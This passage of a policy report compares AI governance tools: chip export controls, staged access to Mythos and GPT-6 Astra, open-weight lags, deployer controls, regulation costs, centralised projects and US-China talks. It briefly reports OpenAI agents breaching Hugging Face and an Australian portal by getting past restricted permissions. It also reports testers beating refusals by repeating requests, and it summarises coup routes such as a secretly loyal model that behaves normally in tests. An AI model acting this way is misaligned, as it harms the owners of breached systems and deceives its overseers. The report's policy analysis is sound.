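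| Reports on large training runs under the 2023 executive order | Oversee every large developer | Revoked |
| Customer checks under SB 1047 | Oversee every large developer | Vetoed |

American chip policy is now almost entirely about denying access to chips. The Diffusion Rule came closest to combining the two aims. It offered large data-centre operators a single authorisation to build in many countries if they kept at least 75% of their restricted chips in the United States and allied countries and reported to the government (Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025)). But it mainly governed where the chips were and who could access them, and it did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

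There is no good evidence that either approach has reduced catastrophic risk. Denial would reduce it if the rival were more reckless, or if a longer lead let American companies take more care. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives some support to the second possibility. In the earlier example, a company with a capability of 0.8 faces a rival at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If export controls cut the rival's capability to 0.3, the chance falls to 50%. But if a second American company stands at 0.7, the leader has to beat that company, so the chance of disaster is 90% and weakening the Chinese rival doesn't change it. The leading American developers compete closely with each other, so denial alone may produce much less caution than its supporters hope.

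Safety conditions on every large buyer would address that competition by slowing all the American companies together. They would also help enforce other rules, because suppliers could cut off a developer that ignored a halt order. No government has tried such conditions on a large scale, so the case for them rests on reasoning alone. The conditions would have to apply to chip purchases as well as rentals, because companies such as Google and Meta own their data centres. Conditions on new purchases would take years to cover most of the chips in use.

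### Limits of compute controls

More efficient training methods weaken chip controls, just as they weaken compute thresholds. If the computing needed to build a dangerous model halved every year, a country with an eighth of the chips it needs today could build the model in three years without acquiring any more. Supporters of the controls reply that defenders could use those three years to prepare, and that developers with more chips benefit from the same methods and should stay ahead.

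A developer could also split training between sites, each too small to attract attention. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centres. Splitting a run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, so sales records should still reveal a very large buyer. The interim rule also adds up the capacity of linked sites. A developer that rented 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies would be harder to catch, since the companies might not know about one another.

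Reports on training runs don't cover the growing amount of computing that models use after training. Controls on sales and rentals avoid this problem because they are mostly based on the number of chips or the amount of capacity, whatever the customer uses it for. They also limit how many copies of a model a rival can run. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a criminal group with a stolen model could do serious harm while staying well below the 750-chip threshold.

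China can respond to export controls by making its own chips. Huang and other critics argue that keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign companies as domestic ones become more capable. If so, selling China more Nvidia chips would not end its push for self-reliance, and would help Chinese developers in the meantime. Supporters of the export controls rely on the restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory to limit how many good chips Huawei can make. This is plausible, but those restrictions need Dutch, Japanese and Korean cooperation for many years.

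Customer checks and location reports also give the US government information about private businesses in other countries. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected back doors in its chips, and compulsory tracking will give foreign buyers another reason to choose other suppliers. Supporters answer that officials need to know only who the largest customers are and how much they use, not what they compute. At $2 an hour per chip, renting 750 H100s costs about $13 million a year, so a threshold at that level would exempt almost every individual and small business. A location check can work without reading a customer's data. A remote switch for disabling chips would be much more dangerous, because a hacker who took control of it could shut down hospitals and banks that relied on those chips.

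## Limits on who may use a model, and duties on those who deploy it

Chip controls affect who can build a powerful model. Once one exists, its developer can still decide who may use it. If defenders get a dangerous ability first, they can fix some weaknesses before attackers get it too. The decision about access also determines what the developer can do later if someone misuses the model.

| Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What it can withdraw | What it can repair |
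|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | Everything, if its logging works | The whole model | The model and its safeguards, before outsiders rely on them |
| Selected partners | Each partner's use, within the contract's terms | One partner's access, or everyone's | Both, for all partners at once |
| Verified users | Accounts tied to a checked identity | An account, which the same person can't easily replace | Both, for all users at once |
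| The public, with safeguards | Mostly what automatic filters flag | An account, though a banned user may open another | Both, for all users at once |
| Anyone, through published weights | Nothing on other people's machines | Nothing that people have already downloaded | New copies only, since nobody has to install a corrected version |

Monitoring also depends on records, and some business customers want the developer to keep none. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a compromise for the company's most capable models. Anthropic retains data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, but it plans to let some customers store the records themselves while automatic checks run on the data.

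### Nine weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, an arrangement that IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls differential access. Some evidence from outside the company supported this caution. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

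The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for using the model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. In June the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. New partners had to have software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and had to meet security requirements before getting the model, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

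By then the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or about 200 each. A team that could check and fix two each working day would need almost five months to get through 200. Anthropic identified verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck, so the number found overstates how much safer the software had become.

Fortune (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that, within weeks of the restriction, a small group of unauthorised people had gained access to the model, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. Each new partner or supplier adds people who could leak access. But leaked access is less serious than leaked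 weights, because the developer can still shut the intruders out once it finds them.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable blocks some risky requests about hacking and biology and passes them to a weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explains. A week before the release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. Anthropic responded to this problem by making Fable block many requests, including requests for work that both defenders and attackers do, so many defenders still needed special access.

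In August, Anthropic began offering business customers a service in which Mythos 5 scans their code and suggests repairs, which a person must approve. Customers receive a list of flaws and patches but have no direct access to the model, so they cannot ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk. This seems right for misuse by customers, though a list of unfixed flaws would still be valuable to a thief.

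In late November, almost eight months after the first announcement, Anthropic still offered the less restricted version only to organisations it had vetted. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access.

### GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions

OpenAI released Astra to the public much sooner but held back its most advanced hacking functions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model met the company's Critical threshold because, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

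A small group of "alpha testers" got those functions first. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. On 3 September OpenAI began offering Astra to organisations in Daybreak, its security programme, for common defensive tasks. Paying ChatGPT users would get the model "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

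Three months later, the restrictions remained. Daybreak has two levels of approval. Individuals can apply for Blue, which covers work such as checking code and responding to attacks. Red covers advanced security assessments, and normally only businesses can get it. Astra refuses fewer hacking requests only when it is used within an organisation that has Red approval. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't resell access.

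The last criterion probably favours a large security firm over a small hospital, and it gives developers a say in who can defend themselves well. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to approve customers, because it considers defensive security a critical revenue stream, according to Fortune.

Checking identities helps because safeguards sometimes fail. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests written to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once 83% of the time. OpenAI has further filters behind the model and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Those limits work much better if a banned user can't return under another name.

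Defenders' experience with Astra is harder to assess than their experience with Mythos. Astra found two unknown flaws during an OpenAI evaluation, and the company began disclosing them to the software's maintainers. This shows that Astra could help defenders find flaws, but not how many flaws they had fixed before others got the model.

### The economic argument for going slowly

Economists have made a more general case for gradual release. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a powerful new technology that spreads across the economy while society learns how dangerous it is. Their argument rests on a few assumptions:

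- The technology might cause serious harm, and nobody knows at first whether it will.
- Evidence about the danger arrives over time.
- An industry that has adopted the technology may be unable to undo the harm or give the technology up.
- Companies do not pay for all the harm they cause.

Suppose ten industries could each gain $10 billion a year from a new AI system. There is a 10% chance it has a hidden fault, which would appear after a year and do $200 billion of permanent damage in every industry using it. If all ten adopt it at once, they gain $100 billion in the first year but face an expected loss of $200 billion. If one industry goes first, it gains $10 billion and faces an expected loss of $20 billion. This trial loses $10 billion on average, but it shows whether the other nine can safely adopt the system and gain $90 billion every year afterwards.

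The best policy in this example is to start small and expand quickly if nothing goes wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that the best path is gradual and typically speeds up over time. Without regulation, companies would expand too fast because they would ignore the damage to other people.

Faster progress can be a reason to wait longer. If the system became twice as productive during the year and the damage grew in proportion, the fault would cost each industry $400 billion. Waiting would still cost each industry little more than the $10 billion it could have earned at the start. This holds only if the damage is large and grows in proportion to productivity, which is plausible for an agent that controls more equipment as it improves, but less so for a chatbot that gives bad advice.

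Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarises the tentative policy conclusion as a tax on machine learning plus restrictions on particular sectors. A tax alone would slow advertising agencies as much as hospitals, even though hospitals' mistakes are harder to undo.

The main objection is that a small trial may not reveal the danger. If a fault appears only when millions of people use a model, or when agents from many companies interact, waiting delays the benefits and society learns little from it. And if people can easily reverse the harm, it may be better to release the model widely and fix problems as they appear. The argument also applies poorly to deliberate misuse, where who gets access matters more than how many people do. Releasing a virus-designing model to 1% of the public would still be reckless, because one terrorist among them could be enough.

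### How long a head start lasts

A restriction is much less useful when someone else releases a comparable model without one. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the study took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. Its measure combines scores on many benchmarks. Because the scores are uncertain, the study recalculated them many times from random samples of the results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the comparisons. Requiring the open model to have a higher central score increased the lag to six months.

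The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch's estimate also leaves out models that laboratories keep to themselves or that lack enough public test results.

An average across many benchmarks doesn't show how quickly open models acquire one dangerous ability. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February and about as capable overall as one from December. That is a lag of about four months in hacking and six overall. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the hacking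 lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. None of these figures applies to biological weapons.

A lag of four to seven months from 7 April would have given Mythos's partners until between early August and early November. Anthropic was more optimistic, predicting in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. AISI warns that the lag it measured does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos, which was an unusually large advance.

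A four-month head start is much more useful to a company that can repair its software in weeks than to a hospital with old equipment that nobody can update without interrupting care. A repair can also help attackers. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them, at a cost of about $1,000 each. For such a flaw, the head start may end when the developer publishes the fix.

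### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can remove its safeguards, copy it and run it where nobody is watching. The safeguards on recent open models hardly impeded AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, but the testers got round the refusals by repeating the request. Open models were also cheaper to run. One long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

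The same low price helps a small company or a university. Researchers can examine and alter an open model's internal workings, which some safety research requires. A hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company, and can keep using the same version for years because the developer can't change or withdraw it. An open model would have stayed available to its users when the government's export order took Fable and Mythos offline in June. Red Hot Cyber points out that security teams at critical infrastructure companies lost a tool they had been using because of that order.

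Open models can also help defenders in an emergency. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points are plausible for hacking, where a good defence can spread as widely as an attack. The critic's case is stronger for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software patch.

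Short of a ban, a government could require tests for specific dangerous abilities before publication, or require developers to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Developers could give researchers deep access to a model on the company's own machines, which would preserve some of the research benefit but not their independence. Hosting sites could remove a dangerous model, but anyone who already had a copy could keep it.

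A government could also make developers wait before publishing weights. If the law barred publication until six months after a comparable closed model appeared, and open models normally took four months to catch up, the rule would delay publication by only about two months. A longer wait would provide more time, but competitors and researchers would have to work with older models.

Banning all powerful open models would sacrifice a lot to prevent harm that most of them can't cause. Requiring tests before publication would sacrifice much less, but it would give limited protection if only one country did so. An American law, for example, would not easily reach the Chinese companies that make GLM and DeepSeek, and people elsewhere could download those models.

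### What a hospital or a bank can control

A deployer knows things about its own business that the developer doesn't. A developer can train an agent to be careful with medical records, but the developer doesn't know which patients a clinic is treating or which employee may approve a payment. The deployer also decides how much damage the agent could do when it does real work.

| Control | Hospital | Bank | Software firm |
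|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent reads only one clinic's records | It drafts payments but can't send them | It works on a copy of the code, with no passwords to live systems |
| Human approval | A doctor signs each prescription | Two employees approve large transfers | An engineer reviews changes before release |
| Logs | Every record the agent opened | Every payment it drafted, and who approved it | Every command and outside connection |
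| Shutdown | Staff switch to a manual procedure | Staff cancel the agent's access and freeze pending payments | Staff stop the agent and restore an earlier version |

Tam advises companies to consider restricting permissions and preparing ways to suspend autonomous functions. Restricting permissions is probably the more reliable of these controls, because an agent without a password can't misuse it, whatever it has learned or been tricked into doing. But the restriction fails if the agent can find another way in, as OpenAI's agents did.

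Human approval becomes a weaker safeguard as the number of requests grows. If an agent asks for approval 500 times a day and each decision takes one minute, a reviewer needs more than eight hours and will soon start clicking without reading. Requiring approval only for actions that are hard to reverse works better. Logs have to be stored where the agent can't alter them. To shut down an agent, staff need to cancel its passwords as well as close the program, because the agent may have started other processes.

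A company that runs open weights on its own machines needs these controls even more, because no developer monitors the model or can switch it off.

### Deployers' duties in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act puts most of its deployer duties on organisations that use "high-risk" systems, a category based mainly on what the system does. American lawmakers have recently focused on agents that break into computers. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Josh Gottheimer's proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write standards for organisations that use agents. The standards would include several layers of security, so that a single failure would not be enough to cause harm.

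| | EU AI Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | Stop Rogue AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Users of systems for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage | Anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage | Organisations that use agents |
| What they must do | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it presents a risk | Pay for the damage, or face prosecution | Follow NIST's standards, if another law or a contract makes them binding |
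| When it acts | Before and during use | After damage | Before and during use |
| Position | Law, but these duties do not yet apply | Bill | Bill |

The European duties closely match the controls a careful hospital or bank would want, but they mostly address ordinary harm, such as an unfair loan refusal or a patient who waits too long. The high-risk category includes safety systems for power and water supplies, and there the duties could help prevent a catastrophe. They would usually not cover a software firm's coding agent, though an agent with access to thousands of customers' systems might be able to do far more damage than one that sorts job applications.

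The Agent Accountability Act more directly addresses the danger that the Hugging Face breach revealed. But it leaves companies to work out which precautions count as reasonable, and a lawsuit or prosecution comes only after an attack. NIST's standards could fill that gap by giving courts a benchmark for a company's precautions. A sensible American law would combine the two and make a few basic controls compulsory for agents that can reach critical systems.

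These rules would do little to stop criminals, who won't limit their own agents' permissions or keep logs that the police could use. They help when an honest deployer's agent makes a mistake, pursues the wrong goal or falls under an attacker's control. Another limit is that each deployer can control only its own agents. If the same fault appeared in agents at a thousand companies on one day, each company would have to notice the fault and shut down its own agents, while the developer of a hosted model could stop them all at once.

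## Concentrated power and development moving abroad

A strict rule can leave fewer companies in control of AI, because large companies can afford to comply and small ones may not be able to. It can also push development into countries without the rule.

### What compliance costs

Writing a safety plan takes roughly the same work whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. In *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute estimated that complying with an early version of New York's RAISE Act would take a developer 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or up to about $560,000 at $200 an hour. Rinehart got these numbers by asking chatbots to read the bill, so they are very rough. New York also later softened the text.

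The table combines a similar figure for paperwork with the audit costs that Brundage and colleagues estimated. It uses $5 million to illustrate their "several million dollars a year" for constant monitoring.

| Yearly cost | Share of $65 billion revenue | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork only, $0.5 million | 0.0008% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Paperwork and a moderate audit, $1.5 million | 0.002% | 0.3% | 7.5% |
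| Constant monitoring by auditors, $5 million | 0.008% | 1% | 25% |

Costs that rise with use favour large companies much less than fixed costs do. The cost of OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, depends on how much computing the monitored models use, so a rival whose models used half as much would pay about half as much.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the best-studied example of a costly rule for technology companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, analytics and similar services. A week after the law took effect in May 2018, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers, and a standard measure of concentration among suppliers had risen by 17%. Google and Facebook gained share. The overall change had faded by the end of the year but persisted in advertising. *GDPR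 and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that the number of new ones fell by half.

The GDPR applied to almost everyone who handled Europeans' data, including very small app makers. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so the European results are weak evidence of what it will do to start-ups. Ball objects that a fixed threshold for frontier models will eventually cover smaller firms, because the frontier keeps moving. At $2 an hour per chip, a training run of 10^26 operations on H100s costs about $140 million and a run of 10^25 costs about $14 million, and both will get cheaper. In California, a start-up that passed 10^26 would still have only the lighter duties until its revenue reached $500 million. The EU has no revenue test, so a $14 million run could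 bring the full duties, although the AI Act allows for simpler ways for small companies to comply.

Licences are more likely to keep newcomers out, because a company can't earn anything from the licensed activity until officials approve the company. American banking shows how hard this effect is to measure. More than 100 new banks a year opened between 1990 and 2008, and only seven in total between 2009 and 2013, when regulators were stricter. But *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) estimated that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least three-quarters of the fall anyway.

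Large companies also influence what the rules require. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. New companies have to build those practices from scratch. But the much stricter SB 1047 met significant industry resistance, which would be odd if strict rules mainly protected established companies.

Restricted access may give large companies a more lasting advantage. The large companies among Mythos's launch partners could use the model to repair their software months before most smaller competitors could. Early access for defenders will always favour those who get it, but a developer could publish its selection criteria and reserve places for small firms.

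### One project or several

If competition makes developers careless, having fewer of them might be safer. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers the extreme case of a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

A single project would end the race between Western companies. Inspectors would have one organisation to watch, and guards would have fewer buildings, employees and suppliers to protect. Even without a race, having fewer projects can reduce the risk. Suppose each of five projects has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 23%, so a single project would have to be more than four times as dangerous as each of the five to be the worse choice. In practice,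 developers share methods and therefore mistakes, which makes the advantage smaller. If all five would fail in exactly the same circumstances, closing four of them would not reduce the chance of a disaster.

Hadshar and Davidson point out that a faster American project could gain a lead large enough to let it slow down, or could frighten China into speeding up. Bureaucracy might also slow the project. The effect on security is uncertain too, because a thief who broke into the only project would get everything, and foreign governments would try harder to break in.

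A single project would also have no rival to find its errors. Amazon's researchers reported the weakness in Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic then used competitors' models to test how serious it was. Government evaluators could do some of this testing for a national project, but they would be judging their own employer's most important programme.

Forethought is very unsure whether centralising AI development would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. *ai centralization and the one ring* warns that a project that reached AGI first could use it to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. The essay is deliberately one-sided, but accepts that having more developers may make it harder for them to agree on high safety standards.

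### How AI could help a small group seize power

A person who attempts a coup normally needs soldiers and officials to obey, and they can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways that advanced AI could remove this obstacle:

- A leader replaces soldiers and staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- A developer secretly trains a model to serve one person. The model behaves normally in tests, and the government then installs it in its military and other institutions.
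- A small group has sole use of the best AI for planning, hacking or designing weapons, so nobody else can defend against it.

A single project makes the third route much easier, because no other company has a comparable model. It also gives one organisation control of every advanced system the government buys. A president who controlled the project would have more power over AI than any licensing official who could favour friendly companies.

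Having several AI companies doesn't remove the danger of concentrated power. If the army buys all its systems from one supplier, a hidden loyalty in that supplier's model is enough to create that danger, and with five suppliers, five sets of insiders might try to plant one. A company whose models speed up its own research might also pull so far ahead of its rivals that it becomes effectively the only project. A private company can also be less accountable than a public project. Four of Anthropic's founders can outvote all its public shareholders, whereas Congress could require a national project to answer to legislators, judges and inspectors from both parties.

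These replies make the choice closer, but a bad single project would be much harder to correct than one bad company among several. The best protections would help under either arrangement. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, training them to refuse to help with coups, and giving several independent bodies access to powerful abilities. Giving more bodies access conflicts with limiting who can use a dangerous model, but a government could reduce the conflict by giving access to the legislature, the courts and outside auditors rather than to more customers.

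An international project could stop one president from controlling everything. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively finds the idea feasible and desirable, but describes itself as closer to a work in progress than finished research. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what would happen if the first AGI project grew into a world government. It recommends a coalition of democracies with fixed voting shares, an interim agreement that expires, and major benefits for countries outside it.

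Temporary terms have worked before. Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, began in 1964 under an interim agreement that gave the United States about 61% of the ownership. In 1973 its members replaced that agreement with permanent terms that reduced American control. But a country that controlled an AGI project's data centres might be able to use them to overrule the other members, which no Intelsat member could have done with satellites.

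A compromise would centralise only pretraining and let private companies adapt and sell the resulting model. This would end the race to build the largest model while preserving competition for customers. But every company's version would inherit any fault or hidden loyalty in the shared model, which is a serious weakness.

### Threats to leave and actual moves

A rule drives AI development abroad only if it is burdensome enough to change a company's plans, and the company then moves its work, withholds its product, or loses out to a foreign competitor. The evidence for each of these is quite different.

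Disclosure rules hardly meet the first condition, since a company with billions in revenue would not relocate to avoid a cost of even $5 million a year. It might relocate to avoid a long wait for approval or a duty to pay for a $1 trillion disaster.

Companies have often withheld products from the EU, usually for a few months:

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
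| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR |
| Meta's Threads | July 2023 | December 2023 | Digital Markets Act, on competition |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR |

Europeans lost something by these delays. But the delays resulted from privacy and competition law, not from rules on catastrophic risk, and no company moved its research because of them. A delay can also have benefits, as when Google added privacy controls to Bard after Ireland's regulator objected.

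Companies have seldom carried out threats to leave over regulation. In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, OpenAI opened several European offices, and in 2025 it signed the Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign the code but also stayed in the European market.

OpenAI warned in 2024 that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so that prediction can't be tested. A later bill, SB 53, did take effect, and no frontier developer has clearly left because of it. OpenAI promised to stay in California when it settled the terms of its restructuring with the state's attorney general in 2025. Elon Musk did move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas, but the law he complained about concerned schools and gender identity.

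All of this evidence comes from fairly light rules. A ban on training large models would give companies a far stronger reason to move abroad, and one past restriction suggests that some research would suffer. In 2001, President Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) found that American work in the field fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. The gap was concentrated in the first few years and later narrowed, partly because American scientists worked with foreign partners.

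A rule that delays research could help foreign rivals more than one that only delays sales. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind the American frontier on average. A 30-day review before release delays sales by up to a month, but the developer can keep working on its next model, so its technical lead barely changes. If developers instead had to wait 90 days before using each new model in research, a developer that trained two such models a year would do research without its newest model for about six months of that year. If all its research stopped during the waits, China could close the gap in about 14 months. In practice, people and older models would continue the research, but the waits could still plausibly reduce the lead.

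### Rules that spread to other countries

A company can escape a rule on production by moving its factory. Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, found that American counties under stricter air pollution rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, relative to counties under looser ones. Some of those jobs probably moved to the counties with looser rules.

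A rule on sales is much harder to escape by moving abroad than a rule on training. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers its model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. A company that left Paris for Texas would still have to comply unless it gave up its European customers. If an American law covered only training done in the United States, a developer could train its model abroad and sell it at home, so the law should also cover imported models.

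A large market's rules can even spread abroad. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". It happens when a company can't afford to leave the market and finds it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere than to make two products. After the EU required a common charging port, Apple put USB-C on iPhones worldwide. But when the EU made Apple allow rival app stores, Apple at first allowed them only in the EU, because it could easily vary the iPhone's software by region.

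Only some of the duties that one jurisdiction places on AI developers also protect people elsewhere. A developer that tests whether a model can help with biological weapons before selling it in Europe has also tested it for everyone else. Better security for the model's weights protects every copy the developer holds. But the developer can switch off misuse filters and monitoring for customers outside Europe.

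The same basic duties have already spread widely. CSIS compared nine state, European and industry frameworks and found that all included a safety framework, risk assessment, risk mitigation and some publication of the plan. Twenty companies had accepted similar commitments in Seoul in 2024, before California or New York passed its law, so legislators may have copied the companies as much as the companies followed the law. The Brussels effect also depends on companies wanting access to the European market, and a Chinese laboratory that publishes its model weights for free has much less to lose if Europe excludes it.

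### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, in which the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". Neither statement limits what a company may build or release.

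China and the US had held their first AI dialogue shortly before, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN) gives 27 November as the confirmed date of the next round. There is no clear public confirmation that this round took place, and no published result.

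The presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In the Chinese account, though, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Trump has declared that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

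The incident channel is the most practical of these commitments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to handle them. The United States hasn't met the first condition, because Congress has passed no reporting law and California's law would not have covered the Hugging Face breach. The channel is needed because a breach in China by an American company's AI agent could look like an American attack. Australia says that an OpenAI agent has already broken into a government health data portal there.

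Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system, which would be the first step towards a shared limit. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the two countries can agree on much more than they did in September, because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

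### Checking a shared limit

Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^27 operations. Each would want proof that the other was complying. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to provide it, which would work roughly like this:

1. Each country declares its large data centres and the chips in them. The other compares the list with sales records, satellite pictures and electricity use.
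2. The chips regularly record a short digital fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights.
3. Inspectors read the records from a random sample of chips.
4. The developer provides a record of the training that produced those fingerprints, and inspectors rerun parts of it to check that it is true.

Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips. If a country used 2,000 of its 100,000 declared chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 150 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 2,000. But they would find nothing if the run took place on undeclared chips. Smuggling makes this problem worse, and so would a growing supply of Chinese chips that no American company sold. Current chips also lack the secure recording that the scheme needs, so both countries would have to replace or modify many of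 their chips.

Other limits would be harder to check. Inspectors could count the chips that run a finished model, but they would need much more intrusive access to learn whether the model was helping to design its successor. Research on better algorithms needs few chips and leaves little evidence for inspectors to find.

A treaty without inspections can fail badly. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme ever known. The military understanding that Bessent described has the same weakness. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer's approval before a strike also leaves nothing the other side could easily inspect.

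## How the constraints compare and combine

The economist Steven Shavell worked out in the 1980s how to choose between safety rules, which act before harm, and liability, which acts afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations:

- whether the company or the authorities know more about the risk;
- whether the company could pay in full for the harm;
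- whether it might escape a lawsuit;
- how much each system costs to run.

### Applying Shavell's considerations to frontier AI

Differences in knowledge mostly favour liability over regulation. A developer understands its own model better than officials do, and if it expects to pay for harm, it has a reason to use that knowledge. Officials who can't tell a risky developer from a safe one have to set the same standard for both.

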